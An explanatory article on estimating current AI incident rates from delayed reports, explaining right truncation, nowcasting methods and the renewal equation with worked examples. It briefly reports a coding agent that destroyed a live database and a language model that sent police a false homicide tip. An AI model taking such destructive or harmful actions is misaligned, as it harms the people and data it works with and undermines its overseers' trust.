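# Estimating the current rate of AI incidents from delayed reports

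## What is a current incident rate, and why do the latest counts run low?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure caused harm or nearly did. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of time, and the current incident rate is the rate over the most recent weeks or months. Anyone who asks whether AI systems are causing more harm this month than last is asking about the current rate.

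Nobody observes the rate of AI incidents directly, so people estimate it from public records. Those records fill up slowly. A journalist may hear of an event months after it happened, and a database editor may add it years after that. The counts for the latest weeks therefore run low even when incidents are not declining, and readers can easily mistake the missing reports for an improvement. Epidemiologists face the same delays in case reports. They use nowcasting to estimate a recent period's final count from the reports received so far, and the renewal equation to turn case counts into a transmission rate, the number of new infections that each infection causes. But a faked election video in one country does not, in any obvious way, cause a robotaxi crash in another, so it is unclear which of these methods work for AI incidents.

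### Incidents, counts, rates and exposure

Most of the public data comes from two sources. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a news story or other document, and the AIID's *About* page names two editors who turn the submissions into numbered incident records. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

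The two projects count different things. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes alleged as well as proven harm, and near misses as well as injuries, provided that the AI system played a meaningful part in the chain of events. For example, it is an incident if a bank clerk stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own odd movement and shuts itself down. The OECD uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards". This second category is broad. In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts as a hazard. The monitor then held about 17,000 incidents and hazards, while the AIID's numbering had reached 1618 at the end of July.

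A count is the number of records that fit some description, so it depends on what an editor treats as one event. The AIID has a single record for an automated moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users wrongly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in deciding how to record the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse families of fraud. An editor could justify one record for the whole scandal or one for each family.

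Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. If a fleet of driverless cars has 12 collisions over 6 million miles one month and 18 over 9 million miles the next, the monthly count rises by half, but the rate stays at 2 per million miles. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure. No such figure is public for most kinds of AI use, so most of what follows is about incidents per unit of time, which doesn't measure how risky each use is.

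### One incident, three dates

Late on 26 February 2026, the developer Alexey Grigorev was using a coding agent, Claude Code, to remove duplicate cloud resources. The agent ran a command that destroyed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later. The incident's occurrence date is 26 February, the day the agent ran the command.

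Grigorev described the accident in a blog post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). The AI Incident Database's copy mentions a workshop "next Tuesday, March 10", so he published it in the first days of March, about a week after the accident. The entry date, when the AIID's editors created Incident 1424, is less certain. The AI Incident Database (2026) includes Incidents 1423 and 1426 in its roundup of additions from February to April, and the next roundup starts at 1471, so Incident 1424 existed by 30 April. The reporting delay was thus about a week if it ends at publication, and up to nine weeks if it ends at entry. Anyone counting February's incidents in the database on 1 March could not have found this one.

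This case became public quickly because the person harmed wrote about it at once. Publication can take much longer when only the developer knows. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July 2026, while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic, the model's maker, told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A researcher counting July's incidents in September could not have found this one.

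Entry depends on the editors' time and interests. Of the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026, some came from recent news and others from working through older reporting (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). One of them, Incident 1476, concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland after a facial recognition lead. Its incident date is June 2021, five years before its entry. The pace also depends on very few people. The AIID's leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

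In the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*, "reporting lag" means the time between the incident date and the first published report. It leaves out the wait between publication and entry into the database. How complete the database is today depends on the full delay from incident to entry.

Even the occurrence date can be approximate. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 998*, ChatGPT allegedly told a Norwegian man that he had killed his sons. The incident is dated 15 August 2024, but according to an editor's note this stands for some day in August. The press reported it the following March. When editors cannot establish when an event happened, Atherton and McGregor let them use the date of a lawsuit or complaint, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the source's publication date. These substitutes make the delay look shorter than it was, sometimes zero,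 and move old harms into recent months.

### How a steady rate comes to look like a decline

In an invented example, exactly 100 incidents happen every month. The database eventually receives reports of all of them, 40 in the month they happen, 30 the next month, 20 the month after that, and the last 10 a month later.

| Month of occurrence | Incidents that happened | In the database on 30 June | In the database on 31 July |
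|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| February | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| March | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| April | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| May | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| June | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| July | 100 | not yet happened | 40 |

The 30 June chart falls from 100 to 40 in three months because many recent incidents have not been reported yet, though a reader might credit a new law or a safer model. In the 31 July chart, April's count has risen back to 100 and the same fall appears one month later. The drop will appear at the right-hand edge every time the chart is updated. It can also hide a real increase. If the true number had doubled to 200 in June, the database would have held 80 of those incidents at the end of the month, and the chart would still have shown fewer incidents in June than in any month from January to April.

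Statisticians call this right truncation. Some recent events are missing from today's data because their reports have not yet arrived. Analysts can see when a known case lacks a detail, but a truncated event has no record to show that it is missing. They can use earlier months to estimate completeness, the share of a period's eventual records that has arrived by now. In the table, completeness on 30 June is 40% for June and 70% for May.

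Counting incidents by entry date removes the false decline. In the invented example, once the database is running steadily, it gains 100 records each month (40 from that month, 30 from the month before, and 20 and 10 from the two months before that). But this count measures how many records are added. The AIID's 148 additions from May to July 2026 are counted this way, and Atherton says their concentrations should not be read as measures of how often harm occurred in those months.

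### Late, never reported, or revised

Lateness is the least serious fault in these records because late reports eventually arrive. An analyst can also measure how long each one took and, with enough of them, estimate how many are still to come.

Incidents that nobody ever reports leave no such trace. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents, and that not all of that coverage reaches the database. Our World in Data, a statistics site that republishes the AIID's annual totals, adds that undercounting is likely to be worse in regions with less media coverage. Ascertainment is the share of all real incidents that is ever recorded, however late. Suppose that 100 incidents happened in June, that the database will eventually hold 50 of them, and that it holds 20 now. Completeness is 40% (20 of 50) and ascertainment is 50% (50 of 100). A perfect correction for delay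 would raise the count from 20 to 50, but it could not recover the 50 incidents that are never recorded. If ascertainment were constant over the years, the corrected counts would show the right trend despite being too low, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is.

Revision can push a count down as well as up. Editors merge two records when they find that both describe the same event. Atherton and McGregor write that editors may also reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. Editors may also correct an incident's date, which moves the incident from one month to another. The OECD's monitor can overcount because it attaches articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a story that returns to the news can be counted twice.

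Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AIID's numbers keep changing, including those for past years. If the total for 2024 is higher today than it was a year ago, the current database alone does not show how much of the rise comes from late entries and how much is the net effect of merging, splitting and redating records. To separate the two, an analyst needs snapshots (dated copies of the database), preferably many.

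### Chance, and more than chance

Suppose that somebody removed every one of these faults. The counts would still jump about. The usual starting point for modelling them is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently of each other at a steady average rate. If the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly *k* events is

P(*k*) = λ^*k* · e^(−λ) / *k*!

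If incidents average four a week, about one week in twenty will have eight or more by chance alone. A newspaper could then truthfully report that incidents had doubled, even though the underlying rate had not changed.

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the mean. The AIID's 148 additions in three months come to about 49 a month. If additions followed the Poisson model at that average, the standard deviation would be about 7, and roughly 95% of months would have between 35 and 63 additions.

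The counts almost certainly do not follow the Poisson model. At least fifteen of the 148 records concern Kosovo, added because reports of manipulated media around the country's election prompted Atherton to read the local press and work backward. When records come in bunches like this, counts vary more than the Poisson model allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. Suppose incidents arrive in bunches of *c*, and the number of bunches follows the Poisson model. If the average number of incidents is λ, the number of bunches has a mean and variance of λ/*c*. Each bunch contributes *c* incidents, so the variance of the incident count is *c*² times as large, or *c*λ. With bunches of four and an average of 49 incidents, the standard deviation is 14 instead of 7, and the ordinary range widens to between 21 and 77. A count of 70 falls within that range, but an analyst who assumed the Poisson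 model would wrongly treat it as a cause for alarm.

Incidents can bunch together in the data because of an editor's research project, as they did here. An election or a popular new product can also set off many separate incidents at about the same time. Or one incident can lead to another, as when a fraudster copies a trick that worked. Only this last cause resembles the spread of an infection, and a large variance in the counts is not evidence that copying took place.

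## How does nowcasting estimate the reports that have not arrived yet?

Nowcasting uses the reporting delays seen in past months to estimate how many reports of recent incidents are still to come. Insurers developed the first such methods. A customer may claim in spring for an accident in December, and the insurer has to set money aside before the claim arrives. Epidemiologists adapted these methods to AIDS in the 1980s and 1990s, and later to influenza, dengue and COVID-19.

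### The reporting triangle

A nowcast starts from a reporting triangle, a table of counts by month of occurrence and length of delay. An analyst needs either an occurrence date and an entry date for every record, or a series of snapshots of the database, to build one. In this invented triangle, today is 30 June and no report takes longer than three months to arrive.

| Month of occurrence | Reported in the same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | In the database on 30 June |
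|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 36 | 34 | 26 | 12 | 108 |
| February | 47 | 27 | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| March | 34 | 32 | 18 | 12 | 96 |
| April | 45 | 25 | 20 | | 90 |
| May | 58 | 47 | | | 105 |
| June | 64 | | | | 64 |

The empty cells belong to the future. A chart of the last column would show incidents falling by 39% from May to June.

Each diagonal holds the reports that arrived in one calendar month. In June the database gained 143 records: 64 about June, 47 about May, 20 about April and 12 about March. If an editor goes on holiday or clears a backlog, the counts change along the whole diagonal.

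### Completing the triangle with the chain ladder

Insurers fill the empty cells with a method called the chain ladder. Mack (1993), in *Distribution-free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, described it as probably the most popular method for this purpose, mainly because it is simple. The analyst keeps a running total for each month of occurrence and calculates the factor by which these totals usually grow at each step.

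January to May have had at least one further month of reporting. Their combined total grew from 220 reports in the month of occurrence to 385 a month later, a factor of 1.75. January to April have had at least two further months, and their total grew from 280 to 360 between the first and the second, a factor of 1.286. Only January to March are old enough for the last step, in which their total grew from 270 to 300, a factor of 1.111. The analyst multiplies the counts for the unfinished months by these factors. June's 64 reports become 64 × 1.75 = 112 after one month, 112 × 1.286 = 144 after two, and 144 × 1.111 = 160 after three, which is the final estimate.

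| Month of occurrence | Total in the same month | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 45 | 70 | 90 | **100** | 4 |
| May | 58 | 105 | **135** | **150** | 9 |
| June | 64 | **112** | **144** | **160** | 18 |

The estimates, in bold, show a rise instead of the apparent fall, from about 100 incidents a month until April to 150 in May and 160 in June. The difference between May and June is well within the error, so it does not show that incidents were still increasing in June.

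The standard errors come from Mack's formula. For each month of occurrence,

(standard error)² = *Ĉ*² · Σ (*σₖ*² / *fₖ*²) · (1/*Cₖ* + 1/*Sₖ*)

Here *Ĉ* is the estimated final count, and the sum runs over the steps still to come. For step *k*, *fₖ* is the growth factor and *σₖ*² measures how much individual months vary around it. *Cₖ* is the month's running total before the step, and *Sₖ* is the combined total of the earlier months used to estimate the factor. The term with *Cₖ* accounts for random variation in the reports still to come, and the term with *Sₖ* for error in the estimated factor.

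The error can be large when few reports have arrived. In one of Mack's examples, on mortgage guarantee insurance, claims grew elevenfold on average between the first year and the second and kept growing for years. For the latest year, less than 1% of the expected final amount had come in, and the standard error was 133% of the estimated outstanding claims.

Mack shows that the method depends on two assumptions. A month's expected next total must be its current total times a factor common to all months, whatever its earlier history, and different months of occurrence must develop independently. A major change in how the insurer handles claims breaks the second assumption because it affects a whole diagonal at once. The AIID could cause the same problem in a triangle of AI incidents by working through older reporting. Mack also warns that the standard error leaves out the chance that the model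 is wrong or that the future will not resemble the past.

### Dividing by completeness

Multiplying June's count by all three factors is the same as multiplying it by 2.5, or dividing it by 0.4. So the chain ladder puts completeness at 40% for a month that has just ended. For a month one step older it is 70%, and for the next 90%. The estimator is

estimated final count = reports so far / completeness

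In *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, Höhle and an der Heiden credit this form to the statistician Jerald Lawless, who published it in 1994. They connect it with the weighting used in surveys, where each answer counts for 2.5 people if only 40% of a group responds.

Its uncertainty follows from the binomial distribution. Suppose that the database will eventually hold *N* incidents from a month, and that each has probability *q* of having arrived by now, independently of the others. The number of reports so far then has mean *Nq* and variance *Nq*(1 − *q*). Dividing the count by *q* divides its variance by *q*², so

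variance of the estimate = *N*(1 − *q*) / *q*

For a month that will eventually have 100 incidents, this gives:

| Completeness | Reports expected so far | Multiplier | Standard error | Range of about 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 1.11 | 3.3 | 93 to 107 |
| 70% | 70 | 1.43 | 6.5 | 87 to 113 |
| 40% | 40 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 76 to 124 |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 20 | 61 to 139 |

When only 20% of reports have arrived, the standard error of the estimate is six times as large as when 90% have. For example, if 100 incidents happened in each of two months, an analyst with 20% of reports expected so far could see 24 for the first month and 16 for the second, both well within the ordinary range, and estimate 120 incidents and then 80.

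These ranges also assume that the analyst knows the completeness exactly. If the analyst uses 20% when the truth is 16% or 24%, 20 reports stand for 125 or 83 incidents rather than 100. The same four-point error has little effect at 90%, where 90 reports would stand for 105 or 96 incidents. A larger number of incidents reduces the relative chance error, but it does not reduce the error from a wrong completeness figure. This is a practical concern for AI incidents, because *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) multiplies the latest month's count of deepfake incidents by up to five, which corresponds to a completeness of 20%.

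The estimator is also weak when counts are small, because it gives zero whenever no reports have arrived, whatever the level of completeness. If five incidents have occurred and completeness is 20%, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none has been reported yet.

### Why observed delays look too short

Estimating the delays from all the records in the database would overstate how complete the recent counts are and make the incident estimate too low. In the invented triangle, 284 of the 559 records arrived in the month of occurrence, which would put completeness at 51% and the estimate for June at 126 incidents instead of 160.

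This is a mistake because June's incidents can only have contributed short delays so far. The observed delays are therefore right truncated too, as Kalbfleisch and Lawless explain in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data* (1991). The bias toward short delays is worse when incidents are increasing, because the newest months then supply a larger share of the records. Averaging only the delays of the latest months makes it even worse.

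Analysts can avoid the bias by comparing each delay only with shorter ones. Lawless did this with the reverse-time hazard, which is the probability that a delay is exactly *d*, given that it is no longer than *d*:

*g*(*d*) = P(delay = *d* | delay ≤ *d*)

To estimate *g*(*d*), the analyst uses only the months old enough for reports delayed by *d* months to have arrived. For a delay of three months, these are January to March. Of their 300 records, 30 had a delay of exactly three months, so *g*(3) = 0.1. January to April have 360 records with delays of at most two months, and 80 of these had a delay of exactly two, so *g*(2) = 0.222. For a delay of one month, *g*(1) = 165/385 = 0.429.

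The analyst then works back from the longest delay. All reports arrive within three months, and 10% take exactly three, so 90% arrive within two. Completeness after one month is 0.9 × (1 − 0.222) = 70%, and in the month of occurrence it is 0.7 × (1 − 0.429) = 40%. The chain-ladder method gives the same estimates because each of its growth factors equals 1/(1 − *g*).

Neither method can estimate delays longer than the maximum the analyst chose, and statisticians disagree about how to handle records that exceed it. Höhle and an der Heiden used a maximum of 15 days and put every longer delay, about 12% of cases, into the last category. Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, advise dropping such cases because moving them can reintroduce truncation bias. For example, a case from 16 days ago with a true delay of 20 days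 would belong in the last category but has not been reported yet.

### Estimating counts and delays together

The chain ladder treats each month separately, so it does not use what neighbouring months suggest about the latest one. Bayesian models use that information. The analyst starts with a probability distribution, called a prior, for each unknown quantity and updates it with the data. This gives a probability for each plausible final count.

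The simplest model that Höhle and an der Heiden propose has a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers, as its prior for the expected count. The final count is Poisson around that expectation, and each event has probability *q* of having arrived by now. If the prior has shape *a* and mean *a*/*b*, the expected number of missing events after *n* reports is

(1 − *q*)(*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *q*)

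Suppose that earlier months lead an analyst to expect 100 incidents, give or take 20 (*a* = 25, *b* = 0.25). June's 64 reports at 40% completeness then give a Bayesian estimate of 146, a little below the chain ladder's 160. If completeness were 20% and 32 reports had arrived, the chain ladder would still give 160, but the Bayesian estimate would drop to 133, because with fewer reports it stays closer to the prior. This steadies the nowcast, but a real jump in the latest month takes longer to show up. The Bayesian estimate can also be above zero when no reports have arrived, unlike the chain ladder's.

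McGough and colleagues went further in a model called NobBS, which they describe in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (2020). They let each week's expected count depend on the week before. The expected number of cases from week *t* that arrive with delay *d* is

*λ*(*t*, *d*) = exp(*α*(*t*)) · *β*(*d*)

where exp(*α*(*t*)) is the expected final count for the week and *β*(*d*) is the share of reports with that delay. The value of *α* follows a random walk: each week it equals the previous week's value plus a random step, and the data determine how large the steps usually are. McGough and colleagues justify this by contagion, since this week's infections come from earlier ones. But the mathematics only needs a rate that usually changes gradually, which could also be true of incidents that do not cause each other.

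McGough and colleagues tested NobBS against Höhle and an der Heiden's method on dengue and influenza-like illness. Doctors and laboratories in Puerto Rico reported only about 4% of dengue cases in the week when symptoms began, compared with 82% for influenza-like illness in the United States. For dengue, the older method gave no nowcast in 45% of weeks because no cases had been reported yet. In the remaining weeks its relative error was 1.24, against 0.46 for NobBS. For influenza-like illness, the older method had slightly smaller errors, but its 95% intervals never contained the final count, while those of NobBS always did and so were probably too wide. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, since McGough and colleagues ran it without its options for smoothing the counts and letting delays change.

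NobBS also substantially overestimated final dengue counts in August 1998 and August 2010, before correcting itself a week later. Both times, the number of cases reported without delay had jumped by 16 or 17 in a week, when the usual change was two or three. When only 4% of cases have been reported, each early report represents 25 cases on average, so a brief burst of fast reporting looks very much like an epidemic.

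The free software package epinowcast combines several of these ideas. It estimates counts and delays together, and its default model for the counts is again a random walk, according to *epinowcast's Model definition and implementation*. Users can replace the random walk with a transmission model that includes a reproduction number. Lison and colleagues, whose work went into the package, found that doing the steps separately could bias the results when delays were long, because smoothing at one stage carries over into the next. Estimating everything together avoided this bias.

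The package can also handle records without an occurrence date, which many incident databases have. It assumes their delays are similar to those of dated records and estimates what share of records lacks a date. Lison and colleagues warn against leaving such records out, because that share can change over time.

### When delays change or counts go down

Nowcasting assumes that current reporting delays resemble past ones. That assumption failed in an outbreak Höhle and an der Heiden studied. In May 2011 contaminated sprouts caused one of the largest recorded outbreaks of a dangerous form of *E. coli*, and hospitals in Germany admitted hundreds of patients with a severe kidney complication. On 23 May the authorities asked local health offices to pass on suspected cases directly, without the usual quality checks, and delays became much shorter.

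Höhle and an der Heiden built a model that treats that date as a changepoint in the delays and uses a smooth curve for the number of patients. After the outbreak, they scored 330 nowcasts by how far the predicted probabilities were from the true counts, where lower scores are better. The combined model scored 1.39 and their simpler Bayesian model 1.77. Lawless's estimator, with a range based on the normal distribution, scored 15.23, partly because it predicted zero with certainty whenever no reports had arrived.

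A version that ignored truncation scored 1.79, almost as well as the simpler model that corrected for it. Ignoring truncation made delays look too short, but delays were also getting shorter, so the two effects partly cancelled. In simulated data with constant delays, the model that corrected for truncation did better throughout. Early in the outbreak, the combined model extended the rising curve too far.

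A changepoint is useful only if the analyst knows the date of the change. Otherwise, the analyst can estimate delays from a moving window of recent weeks, but a short window leaves little data. With a five-week window, NobBS had a relative error of 7.4 for dengue, compared with 0.6 to 0.66 for windows of 12 weeks or more. A short window can still work well when there are many cases and reports come quickly. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* found that a two-week window worked better than a three-week window in spring 2020, when the median delay was two days.

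With epinowcast, analysts can also separate two kinds of change in reporting. Delays can depend on when an event happened, for example if newer incidents are harder to confirm. The chance of a report can also depend on the calendar date, for example if an editor's holiday affects every event still waiting to be reported. Both effects change the hazard, the probability that a report arrives after exactly *d* days given that it has not arrived sooner.

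Downward revisions are harder to model. If editors remove more records from a cell of the triangle than they add, its count is negative, which is impossible under a Poisson or negative binomial model (the latter allows more variation than the Poisson). By default, the package baselinenowcast removes negative counts by reducing the counts at earlier delays. Suppose a month starts with ten records and loses two a month later. The adjusted triangle has eight and then zero, as if the two had never been there. This hides the tendency of early counts to shrink. If the latest month has ten records and two will again turn out to be mistakes, the nowcast will be ten instead of eight. The chain ladder can handle this case if the analyst leaves the negative count in, since a growth factor can be below 1.

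### Eight methods in real time

Most tests of nowcasting use old data, where problems are easier to handle. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes a preregistered test run in real time. Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, eight teams estimated the final number of hospitalisations for that day and each of the previous 28. Six teams were academic, one came from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, and one came from the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

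The figures mattered because Germany used them to decide on restrictions. They also took unusually long to become complete. The official statistic assigned each patient to the date when the health office registered the positive test, and the patient might go into hospital weeks later. The figure for a given date was 50% to 60% complete on that day and about 85% complete after two weeks. Additions made after 70 days still raised the figures by more than 3%.

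Wolffram and colleagues compared every nowcast with the data as they stood on 8 August 2022. They scored the teams' ranges as well as their central estimates. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the final value *y* with probability 1 − *α*, the penalty is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) · (the distance by which *y* falls outside the range)

The score therefore penalizes both wide ranges and ranges that miss the true count. For a 95% range, missing by one patient adds the same penalty as making the range 40 patients wider. The final score averages these penalties over several ranges, together with the error of the central estimate.

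At the national level, most teams reduced the error of the uncorrected figures by about 80%. A team from Ilmenau did best, reducing it by about 90%. For the most recent days, though, the average of all the teams' nowcasts was better than any single one. Across the German states, a team from Karlsruhe narrowly achieved the best overall score with a simpler method than some of the others used, multiplying the latest counts by a factor estimated from past data.

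Nearly all the teams' 95% ranges contained the final value much less than 95% of the time. The exceptions were Ilmenau and, for recent days, Karlsruhe, which both based their ranges on the errors in their own earlier nowcasts. Those errors include the effects of a poor model, which a formula such as Mack's leaves out. Using this approach for AI incidents would require a record of past nowcasts or a test on old snapshots.

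Most teams also ignored delays longer than about 40 days, so their estimates were slightly too low. Karlsruhe later reran its model with a maximum delay of 80 days and did better. Ilmenau had used 84 days from the start, which partly explains its success. It also used the number of positive tests, and it tended to overestimate how many patients would be added within 84 days, which made up for those added later. Under the original rules, late reports were counted for 259 days after the first day but only 100 days after the last. Wolffram and colleagues conclude that it would have been clearer to ask for the number of reports arriving within a fixed maximum delay.

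Several failures had causes outside the models:

- In November 2021 the hospitals in Saxony were overwhelmed and reported more slowly than before. Most models read the missing reports as fewer patients, just when the situation was at its worst.
- In January 2022 Bremen removed a number of entries, probably because they were wrong. Nowcasts made just before this were too high.
- After the Easter weekend in April, reports were unusually low and so were the nowcasts. One team's model then produced an absurdly wide range, which distorted the average of the teams but not their median.
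- When the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta, a smaller share of people with positive tests needed a hospital. Ilmenau's model relied on that share staying constant, and its nowcasts were too high for a while.

The first of these is a particular problem for incident monitoring because a wave of incidents can overload the people who record them, making the records less complete when an accurate count matters most.

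### Letting delays differ between events

In the German data, same-day completeness was above 75% in Bremen but below 50% in Saxony. A single figure for the whole country can therefore give a wrong estimate if the share of cases from each state changes. The same can happen with AI incidents. Suppose 100 incidents usually happen each month. The press covers 50 of them at once, and 90% of these are in the database by the end of the month. The other 50 come out through lawsuits, and only 20% of these are in the database by then. Overall completeness is 55%. If one month has 90 incidents of the first kind and 10 of the second, 83 reports will have arrived by the end of it. Dividing by 0.55 gives 151 incidents, although only 100 happened. Dividing each kind by its own completeness gives the right answer, 81/0.9 + 2/0.2 = 100.

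Splitting the data into groups by hand soon leaves too few records in each one. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) instead lets both the expected number of events and the delay probabilities depend on many features at once. The features describe the entity, such as a region or policyholder, and the period, such as whether a day was a holiday.

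The missing reports make such a model hard to fit directly, so Wilsens and colleagues alternate between two steps. They fill the empty cells with the current model's predictions, then refit the model to the completed table, with one part for occurrences and another for delays. They then repeat both steps. For June in the invented triangle, with completeness fixed at 40%, a first guess of 100 incidents implies 60 missing reports. Adding the 64 reports received gives a new estimate of 124. The next rounds give 138 and 147, and the estimate converges to 160, which is also the chain-ladder estimate.

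Earlier researchers used regression models in the second step and had to specify in advance how each feature affected the result. Wilsens and colleagues replaced these with neural networks or with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees. These models can find curved effects and interactions without being told to look for them. In simulations, they did better than the regression models when such effects existed. XGBoost performed best on Argentinian COVID-19 cases.

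Whether this would help with AI incidents depends on the amount of data. Wilsens and colleagues still need a maximum delay, which cannot be longer than the period their data covers. A flexible model also needs many training records, and the AIID added only 148 incidents from May to July 2026. Analysts do not know details such as severity until somebody reports the incident, so they cannot use those details directly to identify which incidents are missing.

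## How does the renewal equation turn case counts into a transmission rate?

A nowcast corrects recent counts for late reports, but epidemiologists also want to know whether an outbreak is spreading. They measure this with the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new infections that one infection causes. Infections increase if *R* stays above 1, and the outbreak dies out if it stays below 1. Health officials rarely know who infected whom, so they estimate *R* from the counts using the renewal equation.

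### The renewal equation

The equation comes from the study of populations, where this year's births depend on how many people were born in each earlier year and how fertile people are at each age. Epidemiologists replace births with infections:

expected *I*(*t*) = *R*(*t*) · Σ *w*(*s*) · *I*(*t* − *s*)

Here *I*(*t*) is the number of new infections on day *t*, and the sum runs over all earlier days. The weight *w*(*s*) is the share of a person's transmissions that happen *s* days after that person was infected. These weights add up to 1 and describe the generation interval, the time between an infection and the infections it causes. The sum, often written Λ(*t*), is the total infectiousness on day *t*, with each past infection weighted by how infectious that person is that day.

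Suppose people with a disease make 20% of their transmissions one day after infection, 50% after two days and 30% after three. If 60 people caught it yesterday, 50 the day before and 40 the day before that, total infectiousness today is 0.2 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 49. If 74 people catch it today, *R* is 74/49, or about 1.5.

*Estimating Individual and Household Reproduction Numbers in an Emerging Epidemic* (Fraser, 2007) derives the equation from a more general one, in which the transmission rate can depend in any way on the date and the time since infection. The simpler version assumes that the date affects how much people transmit but not how soon after infection they do so. Isolating patients once they fall ill breaks this assumption, because it prevents late transmissions but not early ones. Fraser suggests that analysts could then separately analyze the periods before and after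 isolation was introduced.

Case counts alone cannot supply the generation interval, so it has to come from other evidence, such as household studies that trace who infected whom. If infections grow by 22% a day, *R* is 1.22 when every transmission happens one day after infection, 1.49 when it takes two days and 2.22 when it takes four. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in simulated epidemics, where assuming too long an interval typically pushed the estimate of *R* further from 1 and assuming too short an interval pulled it closer.

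### Estimating *R* from a short series

Dividing each day's infections by total infectiousness gives a rough estimate of *R*. Cori, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics*, added a measure of uncertainty and released the method as a software package, EpiEstim. They assume that each day's infections follow a Poisson distribution with mean *R* · Λ(*t*), and that *R* is constant within a window of recent days. As a function of *R*, the probability of the counts in the window is then proportional to

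*R*^(Σ*I*) · e^(−*R* · ΣΛ)

where both sums run over the days in the window. The prior for *R* is a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b*, which is proportional to *R*^(*a* − 1) · e^(−*bR*). Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents. The result is another gamma distribution, with shape *a* + Σ*I* and rate *b* + ΣΛ, as the online chapter *EpiEstim* sets out. Its mean is the estimate of *R*:

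estimated *R* = (*a* + Σ*I*) / (*b* + ΣΛ)

So the prior has the same effect as adding *a* infections and *b* units of infectiousness. In the next example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, which gives a prior mean of 5. This high starting value is cautious because the estimate won't fall below 1 without real evidence.

The invented disease has a true *R* of 1.5 throughout this series, apart from rounding to whole people.

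| Day | New infections | Total infectiousness | Infections / infectiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | | |
| 2 | 50 | | |
| 3 | 60 | | |
| 4 | 74 | 49.0 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 90 | 59.8 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 110 | 73.0 | 1.51 |
| 7 | 134 | 89.2 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 163 | 108.8 | 1.50 |

Over days 6 to 8, infections total 407 and infectiousness totals 271. The estimated transmission rate is (1 + 407) / (0.2 + 271) = 1.50, with a 95% range from 1.36 to 1.65.

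The relative error of *R*, meaning its standard deviation divided by the estimate, is 1/√(*a* + Σ*I*), so it depends on the number of infections in the window and not on the number of days. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 infections. With three infections and a total infectiousness of 2, the relative error is 50%, and the prior raises the estimate from 1.5 to 1.82.

A longer window contains more infections, but its estimate responds more slowly to changes in transmission. Cori and colleagues tried several lengths on the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore. One-day estimates varied so much that trends were hard to see. Four-week estimates were smooth but fell below 1 later than the others, and the team settled on one week as a good compromise. They also allowed for uncertainty in the timing of transmission, which changed the central estimates by 3% or less and widened the ranges.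 Gostic and colleagues point out that allowing for this uncertainty cannot correct a wrong central assumption about the generation interval.

The basic method also assumes that earlier cases in the same data caused every new one. Cori and colleagues also studied a 2009 influenza outbreak in a Pennsylvania school, where this assumption probably failed. Two late cases, probably infected outside the school, raised the estimate of *R* from 0.2 to 0.9. Analysts can adapt the method if they know which cases came from outside. The formula produces a value of *R* for any series of counts, even if the events are unrelated. A steady 100 unrelated events a day gives an *R* of 1, so a value near 1 is not evidence that the events cause each other.

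### Today's transmission and today's cases

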